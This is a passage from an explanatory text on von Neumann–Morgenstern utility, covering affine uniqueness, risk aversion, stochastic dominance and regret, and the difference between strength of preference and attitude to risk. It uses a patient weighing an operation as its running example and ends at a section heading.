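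### Two patients with the same ranking

A second patient also ranks recovery above chronic pain above death. In the standard gamble, the first patient answers 90% and the second answers 60%. With death at 0 and recovery at 1, chronic pain has a utility of 0.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The operation's expected utility is 0.8 for both, so the first refuses it and the second accepts it.

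The table also shows two transformations of the first patient's utilities. One multiplies them by 200 and adds 50, and the other cubes them.

| | First patient | First patient, 200u + 50 | First patient, cubed | Second patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Chronic pain | 0.9 | 230 | 0.729 | 0.6 |
| Recovery | 1 | 250 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected utility of the operation | 0.8 | 210 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
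| Choice with these numbers | Refuse | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| Step from death to chronic pain, divided by step from chronic pain to recovery | 9 | 9 | 2.69 | 1.5 |

The affine transformation doesn't change the choice, but cubing reverses it. The cubed numbers are the vNM utilities of someone with different preferences, who would answer 72.9% in the standard gamble.

The last row gives the ratio of the two utility differences. For the first patient it is 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1, and after the affine transformation it is 180 to 20, which is also 9 to 1. The ratio equals p/(1 − p), where p is her answer in the standard gamble, so it is the odds of recovery at which she is indifferent. Translating a statement about vNM utilities back into odds like these often helps when it seems obscure. We can't infer whether the first step also *feels* nine times as large to her, since she has only told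 us which gambles she would take.

### Risk aversion

When outcomes are sums of money, we can ask about the shape of the utility function. The game that led Bernoulli to expected utility is an example. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player receives $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected payout (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), so the expected payout is infinite, but people will pay only a few dollars to play.

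If the player's utility is the logarithm of the payout, the game has an expected utility of 2 log 2, or log 4, so it is worth $4 to her. Fishburn reports that Gabriel Cramer proposed the square root in 1728, ten years before Bernoulli's paper. With the square root, the game is worth a little under $6. Both calculations leave out the player's existing wealth, which Bernoulli's own theory included. The logarithm and the square root both increase with money, so they rank sums of money the same way and differ only in how they rank gambles.

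Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, studied a measure of this difference, now known as the Arrow–Pratt measure:

r(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x).

Here u′ is the slope of the utility function and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. A utility function that flattens out as money increases has a negative u″, so r is positive. The second derivative alone would be no use as a measure, because doubling all the utilities doubles it. Dividing by the slope solves the problem. If v = au + b, then v′ = au′ and v″ = au″, and the factor a cancels:

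−v″/v′ = −au″/au′ = −u″/u′.

Other increasing transformations do change the measure. If v = f(u), the chain rule gives

−v″/v′ = −u″/u′ − [f″(u)/f′(u)]u′.

The extra term is zero everywhere only if f″ is zero everywhere, which means f is affine. So preferences over lotteries determine how risk-averse a person is at each level of wealth, but we can't infer anything about her risk aversion from her preference for more money over less.

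For the logarithm, r is 1/x, and for the square root it is 1/(2x), so the logarithm is more risk-averse at every level. Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, links this comparison to the prices of gambles. Three conditions are equivalent: one person's r is at least as high as another's at every level, her utility function is a concave transformation of the other's (an increasing one that never gets steeper), and she never values a gamble at a higher sure amount than the other person does. The logarithm of x is twice the logarithm of √x, which is a concave transformation of √x, so a person with logarithmic utility values the coin game at less ($4) than a person with square-root utility does (almost $6).

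The unit of utility cancels out, but the measure still depends on the unit of money. With square-root utility, r at $100 is 0.005 if we count in dollars and 0.00005 if we count in cents, so a figure for r means little unless we know the currency unit. Raskin and Cochran, in *Interpretations and Transformations of Scale for the Pratt-Arrow Absolute Risk Aversion Coefficient*, found that researchers had overlooked this when they classified people's attitudes to risk.

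### Other ways to represent the same preferences

In the ordinary sense of "represent", preferences over lotteries can be represented by functions that are not positive affine transformations of vNM utility. For example, we can raise e, about 2.718, to the power of each lottery's expected utility. For the first patient, the operation's value goes from 0.8 to e^0.8, or about 2.23, and chronic pain's goes from 0.9 to e^0.9, or about 2.46. The exponential function is strictly increasing, so the new numbers rank every pair of lotteries as the old ones do, even though they are not an affine transformation of the old numbers.

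The theorem still holds because the new numbers are not expected utilities. Death now gets 1, chronic pain 2.46 and recovery 2.72. An operation with an 88% chance of recovery and a 12% chance of death gets e^0.88, or about 2.41. This is less than 2.46, so the patient correctly refuses it. If we instead averaged the new numbers for the outcomes, the operation would get 0.88 × 2.72 + 0.12 × 1, or about 2.51. This is more than 2.46, so she would accept.

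We could keep the new numbers for outcomes if we also changed the rule for combining them. We would raise each number to the power of its probability and multiply the results, instead of multiplying each number by its probability and adding. For the same operation, this gives 2.72^0.88 × 1^0.12, or 2.41 again. So we can't infer risky choices from a list of utilities for outcomes without knowing which rule goes with it. Affine uniqueness holds once we choose probability-weighted averaging as the rule.

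In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves says that a function on outcomes *expectationally represents* a person's preferences over lotteries if its expected value represents them. Affine uniqueness holds for these functions, but not for every function that ranks lotteries in the person's order of preference. Denti makes the same restriction by stating his theorem for *linear* functions, whose value for a mixture is the weighted average of their values for its parts.

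The distinction has led to a long dispute about what vNM utility can support. Weymark (2004), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, recounts that he and the economist Amartya Sen argued that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is ordinal, because any increasing transformation of expected utility represents the same preferences. The mathematics is right, but whether it makes the theory ordinal depends on whether the averaging rule is part of the theory or just a convenient way to write it down. Weymark (2005), in an article of the same title, accepts that John Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, though he still objects to their proposal.

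Economists found the theorem confusing from the start, and according to Fishburn, it took about a decade after 1944 to clear up the misunderstandings. One cause was the word "utility", which had long meant a measure of satisfaction, and some writers wished that von Neumann and Morgenstern had chosen another word. Another cause was that they stated the axioms tersely and published their proof only in the second edition, in 1947. William Baumol described the result in 1958 as "the cardinal utility which is ordinal". The patient says only which of two options she prefers, not how much more she likes it. The cardinal scale comes from applying these comparisons to lotteries and requiring the averaging form. Debreu's utilities for separate goods work similarly, except that the required form is a sum over goods.

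### The missing zero

A puzzle from an online forum, *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations*, appears to refute the theorem. A person has a utility of 3 for vanilla ice cream and 8 for chocolate. She prefers a 50% chance of chocolate to vanilla for certain, because 0.5 × 8 = 4, which is more than 3. Adding 4 to her utilities is a positive affine transformation, so it should not affect her preferences. But vanilla now has a utility of 7 and chocolate 12, and 0.5 × 12 = 6, which is less than 7, so she now seems to prefer vanilla for certain.

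The calculation mistakenly leaves out an outcome. If she takes the gamble, she has a 50% chance of getting no ice cream. Leaving this out of the first calculation didn't affect the result because its utility was 0. But the transformation has to apply to every outcome, so the utility of no ice cream should go from 0 to 4. The gamble's expected utility is then 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, which is still more than 7. If we leave out no ice cream, the gamble gets only half of the added constant, while the sure option gets all of it.

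The same mistake could mislead the patient's doctor. With utilities of 0 for death, 0.9 for chronic pain and 1 for recovery, the patient should accept an operation with a 95% chance of recovery and a 5% chance of death. If the doctor adds 4 to the utilities of chronic pain and recovery but leaves death at 0, the operation's expected utility is 0.95 × 5 = 4.75, against 4.9 for chronic pain, so the patient should apparently refuse. If the doctor also adds 4 to death, the operation's expected utility is 4.95 and the patient should accept, as before.

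One reply to the puzzle recommends never thinking about a utility on its own, and using the ratio

[u(x) − u(z)] / [u(y) − u(z)]

for three outcomes x, y and z. With chocolate as x, vanilla as y and no ice cream as z, the ratio is 8/3 before the transformation and (12 − 4)/(7 − 4) after it, which is again 8/3. The ratio always needs a third outcome, so it is much harder to forget one.

Death is at 0 on the patient's scale only because it was the worst outcome we considered. Suppose the surgeon mentions a severe brain injury, which the patient thinks is worse than death, and the patient is indifferent between death and a gamble with a 20% chance of recovery and an 80% chance of the injury. If we put the injury at 0 and keep recovery at 1, death gets 0.2. Chronic pain is still as good as a 90% chance of recovery and a 10% chance of death, so it gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. The original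 operation gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, so she still refuses it. Death's utility has risen from 0 to 0.2, but death is no more attractive to her than before, and the step from death to chronic pain is still nine times the step from chronic pain to recovery.

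## How many choices between lotteries a ranking alone can settle

Suppose a person strictly ranks n outcomes, and we set the utility of the worst at 0 and the best at 1. Her preferences over lotteries determine the other utilities, but her ranking alone requires only that they lie between 0 and 1 in the right order, which leaves n − 2 numbers free. If the outcomes are recovery, chronic pain and death, only the utility of chronic pain is free. Adding a fourth outcome, a life with occasional pain, adds a second free number. With only two outcomes, both utilities are fixed, so her lottery preferences tell us nothing more than her ranking does.

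Some choices do not depend on the free numbers. The patient should prefer an operation with a 95% chance of recovery to one with an 80% chance, whatever the utility of chronic pain.

### The dominance theorem

Suppose the patient's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but we know only how she ranks the outcomes. A lottery P *first-order stochastically dominates* a lottery Q if, for every outcome, P gives at least as high a chance as Q of that outcome or something better. The theorem is that P dominates Q in this sense if and only if every increasing utility function gives P at least as high an expected utility as Q.

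For example, suppose a hospital has three experimental treatments, A, B and C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Chronic pain | 30% | 20% | 5% |
| Occasional pain | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Recovery | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| *Chronic pain or better* | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| *Occasional pain or better* | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| *Recovery (the best)* | 40% | 30% | 40% |

The last three rows show that A and C both dominate B. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because A gives a better chance of surviving and C gives a better chance of occasional pain or no pain.

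To prove the theorem, number the outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let Pₖ be the chance that P gives xₖ or better. (The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) calls these chances the "counter CDF".) The expected utility of P is then

u(x₁) + Σ [u(xₖ) − u(xₖ₋₁)]Pₖ,

where the sum runs from k = 2 to n. She gets u(x₁) whatever happens, and she gains the step from xₖ₋₁ to xₖ whenever the result is xₖ or better. Mathematicians call this rearrangement summation by parts. Subtracting the same expression for Q gives

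EU(P) − EU(Q) = Σ [u(xₖ) − u(xₖ₋₁)](Pₖ − Qₖ).

If u is increasing, every step is positive. If P dominates Q, no difference Pₖ − Qₖ is negative, so the sum is positive unless P and Q are the same lottery, in which case it is zero.

If P does not dominate Q, then Pₖ is less than Qₖ for some k. A utility function can rank the outcomes correctly and still put almost the whole distance from 0 to 1 into the step from xₖ₋₁ to xₖ. The sum is then negative, so Q has the higher expected utility under that function.

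With utilities of 0, 0.9, 0.96 and 1, the patient's steps are 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04. Treatment A beats B by 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.06 × 0 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.094, and it beats C by 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.033. But the second result depends on her numbers, because A is better than C only if the step from death to chronic pain is more than four times the step from chronic pain to occasional pain. Someone with utilities of 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1 has the same ranking, but the first step is only twice the second, so C is better for that person.

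Dominance can also be understood as improving some outcomes and worsening none. Suppose that, out of every 100 patients on treatment B, we could save 10 who would have died, leaving them with chronic pain, and give a full recovery to 10 who would have had occasional pain. The results would then be exactly those of treatment A. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that if one lottery over money dominates another, we can always get it by raising some of the other's payouts and lowering none. *Dynamic Programming* gives a similar example: the number of heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin dominates the number in 10, because eight more tosses can add heads but can't remove any.

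Quirk and Saposnik (1962) gave an early treatment of first-order dominance in *Admissibility and Measurable Utility Functions*. The survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* traces forms of the idea back to 1932, but dates its extensive use in economics and other fields from 1969–1970.

A ranking therefore settles a choice between two lotteries when, and only when, one dominates the other. It can't settle any question in the standard gamble unless the chance of recovery is 0 or 1, because a gamble between recovery and death gives a higher chance of recovery than chronic pain for certain, but a lower chance of chronic pain or better. The patient's answers to these questions provide the information that her ranking lacks.

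### How often one lottery dominates another

Fried (2019), in *The probability that two random points on the n-probability simplex are comparable*, calculated that when two lotteries over the same n outcomes are drawn at random, one dominates the other with probability 2/n. The draws are independent and uniform, so no list of probabilities is favoured over any other. One way to draw such a lottery is to cut a stick of length 1 at n − 1 random points and use the lengths of the pieces as the probabilities.

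| Outcomes | Free numbers in the utility function | Pairs of lotteries that the ranking settles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 8 | 20% |
| 100 | 98 | 2% |

Fried's proof uses integrals over all possible lotteries. A shorter proof starts by listing the differences between the two lotteries' probabilities, P(x) − Q(x), from the best outcome to the worst. These differences sum to zero because each lottery's probabilities sum to one. P dominates Q if no running total is negative.

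The uniform draw treats all outcomes alike, so every rearrangement of the differences is equally likely. In particular, we can start the list at any point and, on reaching the end, continue from the beginning. This gives n equally likely lists. Suppose there are four outcomes and the differences are 0.10, −0.25, 0.20 and −0.05:

| Start from | Running totals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10, −0.15, 0.05, 0 | Neither dominates |
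| −0.25 | −0.25, −0.05, −0.10, 0 | Q dominates P |
| 0.20 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.25, 0 | P dominates Q |
| −0.05 | −0.05, 0.05, −0.20, 0 | Neither dominates |

Exactly one starting point makes P dominate, whatever the differences are. In the original order, the running total is lowest after the second number, at −0.15. If we start just after this low point, the total never falls below where it started. If we start anywhere else, the total falls below where it started when it reaches the low point. (Two low points could tie, but this has probability zero.) So P dominates Q with probability 1/n. By the same argument with the highest point, Q dominates P with probability 1/n, so one lottery dominates the other with probability 2/n.

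Combinatorialists use the same trick for whole numbers. *Algebraic and geometric methods in enumerative combinatorics* (2014) credits the "Cycle Lemma", about strings of 1s and −1s, to Dvoretzky and Motzkin. *A note on the transversal size of a series of families* (2015) proves a version due to Raney, in which the whole numbers sum to 1 and exactly one starting point keeps every running total positive. With whole numbers, the running total can reach its lowest point more than once, so *The bricklayer problem and the Strong Cycle Lemma* starts the sequence after the last of these points.

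*The restrictiveness of the hazard rate order* (Fried, 2021) also reports a computer test with 10,000 random pairs of three-outcome lotteries, repeated 100 times. The second lottery should dominate the first in a third of the pairs, and the results were consistent with this.

These percentages assume that lotteries are drawn uniformly, but the options people actually face are not. Even with three outcomes, the share of comparisons that the ranking settles varies greatly from one lottery to another. Fried's formula implies that a random lottery dominates a given one with probability d² + 2dm, where d is the given lottery's chance of the worst outcome and m is its chance of the middle one. For the 80% operation, this is 0.2² = 4%. By symmetry, the operation dominates a random lottery with probability 0.8² = 64%, so the ranking settles 68% of its comparisons.

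Chronic pain with certainty carries no chance of recovery and no chance of death. Almost every random lottery carries some chance of both, so it neither dominates staying in pain nor is dominated by it. The patient's ranking alone therefore can't settle whether to accept such a treatment. Real medical choices are probably harder to settle than random ones in general, because a doctor has little reason to offer a treatment that another one dominates.

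### The cost of guessing

The hospital program has only the patient's ranking but must still decide whether to operate. Let p be the operation's chance of success and c the unknown utility of chronic pain. Operating is better for her exactly when c is less than p.

The *regret* of a choice is how much less expected utility it gives the patient than the better option. If the program refuses the operation, its regret is p − c when c is below p. This approaches p as c approaches 0, where chronic pain is almost as bad as death to her. If the program accepts, its regret is c − p when c is above p, and this approaches 1 − p as c approaches 1.

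For the 80% operation, refusing risks a regret of up to 0.8 and accepting risks up to 0.2. A regret of 0.2 is as bad for the patient as a drop of 20 percentage points in her chance of recovery and an equal rise in her chance of death. If the program is meant to minimize the largest possible regret, it should accept. But under this rule, the program would operate on the first patient, for whom c is 0.9, against her wishes and with a regret of 0.1.

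The program could also randomise. Suppose it accepts with probability q. Its worst-case regret is (1 − q)p if chronic pain is very bad and q(1 − p) if it is very mild. Raising q lowers the first number and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

(1 − q)p = q(1 − p), which gives q = p.

The program should therefore accept with the same probability as the operation's chance of success, and its worst-case regret is then p(1 − p).

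| Chance of success | Worst regret if it refuses | Worst regret if it accepts | Worst regret if it accepts with probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

With the better fixed choice, the loss can be as much as half the distance between death and recovery, and randomising reduces this maximum to a quarter. But randomising is useful only as a hedge when the program doesn't have the value of c. With that value, it could always do at least as well by picking the better option. Most patients would also be unhappy to learn that a random number had decided whether they had surgery. The worst-case rule also gives full weight to extreme values of c, however unlikely they are. If the hospital had reason to think that most patients with this ranking have a c of around 0.9, it would do better to refuse surgery.

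The same method works for any two lotteries. With the utilities of the worst and best outcomes fixed at 0 and 1, the steps between neighbouring outcomes sum to 1, so the difference in expected utility is a weighted average of the differences Pₖ − Qₖ. The worst-case regret of choosing P is therefore the largest value of Qₖ − Pₖ at any rank. Treatment A is 20 percentage points less likely than C to result in "occasional pain or better", while C is 5 points less likely than A to result in "chronic pain or better". So choosing A risks a regret of up to 0.2, and choosing C risks up to 0.05. If the program chooses A with probability 0.2 and C otherwise, its worst-case regret is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04.

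### What risk aversion adds

When the outcomes are sums of money, we often know more than the ranking. Most people are risk-averse about large sums, so their utility functions are concave (they never get steeper). *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) assumes an increasing, concave function when estimating utilities from people's inconsistent answers.

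Suppose the patient has a legal claim and can either settle for £100,000 or go to court, with an even chance of getting £200,000 or nothing. Neither option first-order dominates the other, because settling gives a better chance of at least £100,000 and going to court gives a better chance of £200,000. The gain from nothing to £100,000 is the same amount of money as the gain from £100,000 to £200,000, so if her utility is concave, the first gain is worth at least as much to her as the second. Settling raises her chance of the first gain by 50 percentage points and lowers her chance of the second by the same amount, so it is at least as good for her as going to court.

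The general condition is *second-order stochastic dominance*. *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects* (Hadar and Russell, 1969) is a standard early source. To check whether P second-order dominates Q, we multiply each difference Pₖ − Qₖ by the size of the step in money and add up the products, starting from the lowest amount. P dominates Q if the running total is never negative. Every increasing concave utility function then gives P at least as high an expected utility as Q.

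The proof is another summation by parts. Let sₖ be the utility per pound over step k, and let Tₖ be the running total up to that step. The difference in expected utility is

(s₂ − s₃)T₂ + (s₃ − s₄)T₃ + … + (sₙ₋₁ − sₙ)Tₙ₋₁ + sₙTₙ.

Concavity means utility per pound never rises, so no bracket is negative, and sₙ is positive because utility is increasing. If no running total is negative, then neither is the sum. If some running total is negative, a function that rises steadily up to that amount and hardly at all beyond it gives Q the higher expected utility.

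For the settlement, the products in thousands of pounds are 0.5 × 100 = 50 and −0.5 × 100 = −50, so the running totals are 50 and 0. If the offer falls to £90,000, the products are 0.5 × 90 = 45 and −0.5 × 110 = −55, and the last total is −10. The last total always equals the difference in expected money, so a lottery with a lower average payout cannot second-order dominate one with a higher average. Whether the patient should take £90,000 depends on how risk-averse she is. With a utility of √x she should settle, but with x^0.9, which is only slightly concave, she should go to court.

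Concavity also settles more choices between random pairs of lotteries. Suppose two lotteries over nothing, £100,000 and £200,000 are drawn uniformly at random. The differences between their probabilities of each outcome can come in six orders from smallest to largest, and the middle difference can be positive or negative, which makes 12 equally likely cases. One lottery first-order dominates the other in eight of these cases, so the ranking alone settles two thirds of pairs. Adding concavity raises the share to five sixths, because one lottery second-order dominates the other in ten cases.

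Concavity doesn't help with the operation, because death, chronic pain and recovery are not amounts of anything. A utility function is concave when equal increases in a quantity, such as money, add less and less utility, and here there is no quantity to increase.

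## Strength of preference and attitude to risk

On the first patient's vNM scale, the step from death to chronic pain is nine times the step from chronic pain to recovery. It does not follow that being saved from death would matter nine times as much to her as being cured of the pain. That is a claim about her *strength of preference*, which is how much more she likes one outcome than another, compared with the difference for other pairs of outcomes.

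Economists argued from the 1930s to the 1950s about whether strength of preference means anything and whether gambles reveal it. Some methods produce a cardinal utility without gambles, and we can compare vNM utility with the result.

### Ranking improvements

People seem to compare gaps between their preferences quite easily. According to the Mises Institute's *Utility Theory*, the economist Lionel Robbins admitted, while defending ordinalism, that he preferred a Rembrandt to a Holbein far less than he preferred a Holbein to a Munnings. Pareto had considered such comparisons in 1909 but thought them too imprecise for science. In 1934, Oskar Lange claimed that if people could make them, utility would be cardinal.

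Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, report that Lange's proof was unsound and that the mathematician Franz Alt repaired the idea in 1936. Alt started with a ranking of pairs of outcomes, put axioms on it and derived a utility function. A function u represents such a ranking if

u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z)

exactly when the person prefers w to x at least as strongly as she prefers y to z.

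A complete and transitive ranking of pairs is not enough for this. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, uses two further conditions:

- *Reversal*: if going from x to w is at least as large an improvement as going from z to y, then going back from w to x is at least as large a loss as going back from y to z.
- *Concatenation*: if each of two successive steps is at least as large as its counterpart in another pair of successive steps, then the whole journey is at least as large too.

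If the ranking is also continuous, and the outcomes form a continuum (such as all levels of pain from none to the worst), a continuous u exists exactly when these conditions hold. Wakker notes that Lloyd Shapley generalised Alt's theorem in 1975, using a "crossover" axiom in place of concatenation and reversal, along with some monotonicity conditions. Under the crossover axiom, if a exceeds b by as much as c exceeds d, then a exceeds c by as much as b exceeds d. Shapley's outcomes were points on a line. *On the notion of measurable utility* (Caldini, 2022) extends his theorem to connected sets of outcomes that have a countable dense subset.

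The resulting utility is unique up to positive affine transformations. If we give the worst outcome utility 0 and the best utility 1, then an outcome m must have utility 1/2 when the improvement from the worst to m equals the improvement from m to the best. Halving again gives outcomes at 1/4 and 3/4, then at the eighths, and so on, until every other outcome lies between two fractions as close together as we like. Any other function that represents the ranking of improvements must put the same outcomes halfway, so it can differ only in its zero and unit.

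This argument works only if every pair of outcomes has a midpoint, so the set of outcomes has to be rich. With only a few outcomes, very different utilities may fit the same ranking of improvements. Suppose the patient can rank all six improvements between death, chronic pain, occasional pain and recovery. The table lists them from smallest to largest. Chronic pain has a utility of 0.6 and occasional pain 0.7 in the first set of utilities, compared with 0.9 and 0.92 in the second.

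| Improvement | Size with 0.6 and 0.7 | Size with 0.9 and 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic pain to occasional pain | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Occasional pain to recovery | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Chronic pain to recovery | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Death to chronic pain | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Death to occasional pain | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Death to recovery | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both sets put the six improvements in the same order, so her ranking is consistent with both, although they are not affine transformations of each other. A tie would be more informative, because if the steps on either side of chronic pain were equal, its utility would have to be exactly 0.5. Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes used this in 1956, with axioms that gave finitely many outcomes equally spaced utilities.

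Even a rich ranking of improvements determines utility up to positive affine transformations only if we agree to represent improvements by differences. Baccelli and Mongin point out that ratios would work too. If the patient finds the step from death to chronic pain equal to the step from chronic pain to recovery, we can assign the three outcomes 0, 0.5 and 1 and compare differences, or assign them 1, 3 and 9 and compare ratios. Baccelli and Mongin call a utility *relatively cardinal* if it is unique up to positive affine transformations only within a chosen format. vNM utility is also relatively cardinal, because its uniqueness depends on choosing the averaging rule.

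The debate was liveliest between 1934 and 1938, according to *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution*. Allen objected in 1935 that no act of choice could express a comparison of two improvements, so the only evidence for it would come from introspection or asking people. Paul Samuelson worked out proper conditions for cardinality in 1938 but remained sceptical. Fiévet (2022), in *On the shoulders of giants*, argues that Samuelson and Lange disagreed less about the mathematics than about how people think about such changes.

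### Utility as a sum over attributes

Debreu's route to cardinal utility, which he published in 1960, requires neither gambles nor comparisons of improvements. It uses ordinary preferences between bundles with several attributes. Suppose the patient has x hours of physiotherapy, y hours of home help and z outings a month, all above zero, and the product xyz represents her ranking. So does its logarithm, which is a sum with one term for each attribute:

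log x + log y + log z.

The main condition for such a sum is independence. If two bundles have the same number of outings, her preference between them must not depend on that number, and likewise for the other attributes. Wakker proves that if at least three attributes matter to a person and each varies over a continuum, a continuous additive utility exists exactly when the person's ranking is complete, transitive, continuous and independent.

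We can build the scale for physiotherapy from her exchanges, with outings held fixed. She is indifferent between:

- 1 hour of physiotherapy with 6 hours of help, and 2 hours with 3.
- 2 hours of physiotherapy with 6 hours of help, and 4 hours with 3.
- 4 hours of physiotherapy with 6 hours of help, and 8 hours with 3.

Increasing physiotherapy from 1 hour to 2, from 2 to 4, or from 4 to 8 makes up for the same loss of help, from 6 hours to 3. In any additive utility function, these three increases must therefore add the same amount of utility. If 1 hour of physiotherapy has utility 0 and 2 hours have utility 1, then 4 hours have utility 2 and 8 hours have utility 3.

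Let V₁, V₂ and V₃ be the three terms of the sum. The permitted changes are

V₁ → aV₁ + b₁, V₂ → aV₂ + b₂, V₃ → aV₃ + b₃,

with the same positive a throughout but a separate constant for each attribute. The constants add the same total to every bundle, so they cannot affect a comparison. The scale factor has to be common because the exchanges link the attributes. On the scale above, the step from 3 to 6 hours of help is also worth 1. If we doubled the term for physiotherapy alone, going from 1 hour to 2 would be worth 2 and would no longer balance the loss of help.

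With only two attributes, any ranking on which more of each is always better satisfies independence. An additive utility therefore needs an extra condition, named after Gerhard Thomsen: if (a, t) is as good as (b, s), and (b, v) is as good as (c, t), then (a, v) must be as good as (c, s). Adding the two equations and cancelling the terms for b and t shows that every additive utility satisfies this condition. Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (reprinted in 1983) starts from a geometric theorem of Thomsen and Wilhelm Blaschke about when three families of curves can be straightened into three families of parallel lines. For two attributes, the families are the lines of constant x, the lines of constant y and the indifference curves. Debreu used the same theorem for lotteries and for choices that vary at random.

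The patient's additive utility determines how she trades one attribute for another, but not how she ranks gambles. The functions log(xyz), xyz and −1/(xyz) all increase with her additive utility, and any of them could be her vNM utility. Suppose she faces an even chance of 1 or 4 hours of physiotherapy, with everything else fixed. The gamble is worth 2 certain hours to her if her vNM utility is log(xyz), 2.5 if it is xyz, and 1.6 if it is −1/(xyz).

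### The argument from gambles

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem seemed to answer Allen's objection, because it produced utility differences from choices. Many participants in the post-war debate concluded that these differences measured strength of preference. For any four outcomes w, x, y and z, their argument goes as follows:

1. The patient's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms, so the expected value of u represents them.
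2. She prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of x or y.
3. Therefore ½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(x) + ½u(y), which we can rearrange as u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z).
4. If she switches from the lottery over x and y to the lottery over w and z, she gets w instead of x half the time and z instead of y the other half. She wants to switch, so she must prefer w to x more strongly than she prefers y to z.
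5. So differences in u rank her strengths of preference.

In the operation example, w and z are both chronic pain, x is death and y is recovery. The patient prefers chronic pain for certain to an even chance of death or recovery. According to step 4, she must therefore prefer chronic pain to death more strongly than she prefers recovery to chronic pain.

Step 3 is only algebra, so the dispute is about step 4, which assumes that when two changes are equally likely, a person always favours the one that matters more to her. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected in 1957 that nothing in the theorem supports this assumption. The axioms concern preferences between lotteries, and none compares one improvement with another. Baccelli and Mongin find the objection simple but powerful. In their view, differences in vNM utility describe attitudes to risk, and anyone who wants them to describe strength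 of preference as well must add axioms.

Step 4 could be such an axiom. Suppose a function s represents the patient's ranking of improvements, and she always chooses between even-chance lotteries by comparing the improvements as step 4 describes. Then differences in u and in s rank all improvements in the same order. If the set of outcomes is rich enough, the uniqueness theorem for differences implies that u is a positive affine transformation of s. Without the axiom, we know only that u and s rank the outcomes themselves in the same order, so each is a strictly increasing function of the other.

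### A patient with equal gaps

Suppose the first patient compares improvements directly and judges the step from death to chronic pain to be as large as the step from chronic pain to recovery. Her strength-of-preference scale is then 0, 0.5 and 1. In the standard gamble, she still requires a 90% chance of recovery.

If she gambled according to strength of preference alone, she would be indifferent between chronic pain and an even chance of recovery or death. But she is cautious and turns down every operation with a success rate below 90%, so she wants the chance of gaining a step to be at least nine times the chance of losing an equal one. Her preferences between lotteries still satisfy all four axioms.

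The difference is easier to see if we add occasional pain, which has a vNM utility of 0.96. Suppose she puts it at 0.67 on her strength scale.

| | Strength of preference | vNM utility |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 0 |
| Chronic pain | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Occasional pain | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Recovery | 1 | 1 |
| Step from chronic to occasional pain | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Step from occasional pain to recovery | 0.33 | 0.04 |

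The two scales rank the outcomes in the same order, but they differ in which of the last two steps is larger. Using vNM utility to infer which improvement this patient cares about more would give the wrong answer.

Treating a measure of her strength of preference as a vNM utility is just as serious a mistake. If the hospital's designers asked her to place chronic pain on a line from death to recovery, she would point to the middle. A program that used this 0.5 as a vNM utility would choose the operation with an 80% chance of recovery, even though she refuses it. Her answer in the standard gamble is the relevant number for deciding about the operation, whatever it shows about her feelings.

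In *Between Worlds*, Moscati and Zappia (2024) credit Daniel Ellsberg, writing in 1954, with being the first to clarify the peculiar sense in which von Neumann and Morgenstern used "utility". Their utility and the traditional utility of sure outcomes could both be cardinal and still be different scales. Beck and Alexandrova, in their *Book review* of Moscati's *Measuring Utility*, explain that Milton Friedman and L. J. Savage had at first identified the two. Baumol replied from the ordinalist side that the curvature of the traditional function changes under increasing transformations, so if the two were the same, economists could change a person's attitude to risk by choosing another function to represent her.

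Baumol's argument works against identifying vNM utility with the traditional utility function, but it does not make vNM utility ordinal. In his reply, Friedman accepted that the two were distinct, so the traditional function could be ordinal while vNM utility was cardinal. He came to treat vNM utility as a tool for predicting choices rather than a description of what causes them. According to Beck and Alexandrova, separating the two functions let economists use both ordinal and cardinal utility without conflict.

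Money shows how much this separation leaves open. Let s(x) be the strength-of-preference scale for money and let vNM utility be u = f(s). The formula for transforming the Arrow–Pratt measure of risk aversion gives

−u″/u′ = −s″/s′ − [f″(s)/f′(s)]s′.

The first term on the right measures how quickly extra money loses its importance to the person, and the rest measures her caution. Suppose her vNM utility is the logarithm, so that her risk aversion at £100 is 0.01. If her strength scale is the square root of money, each part contributes 0.005. If her strength scale is also the logarithm, the first term is the full 0.01 and she has no extra caution. She would accept the same gambles in both cases because her vNM utility is the same.

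### Bernoulli's hypothesis

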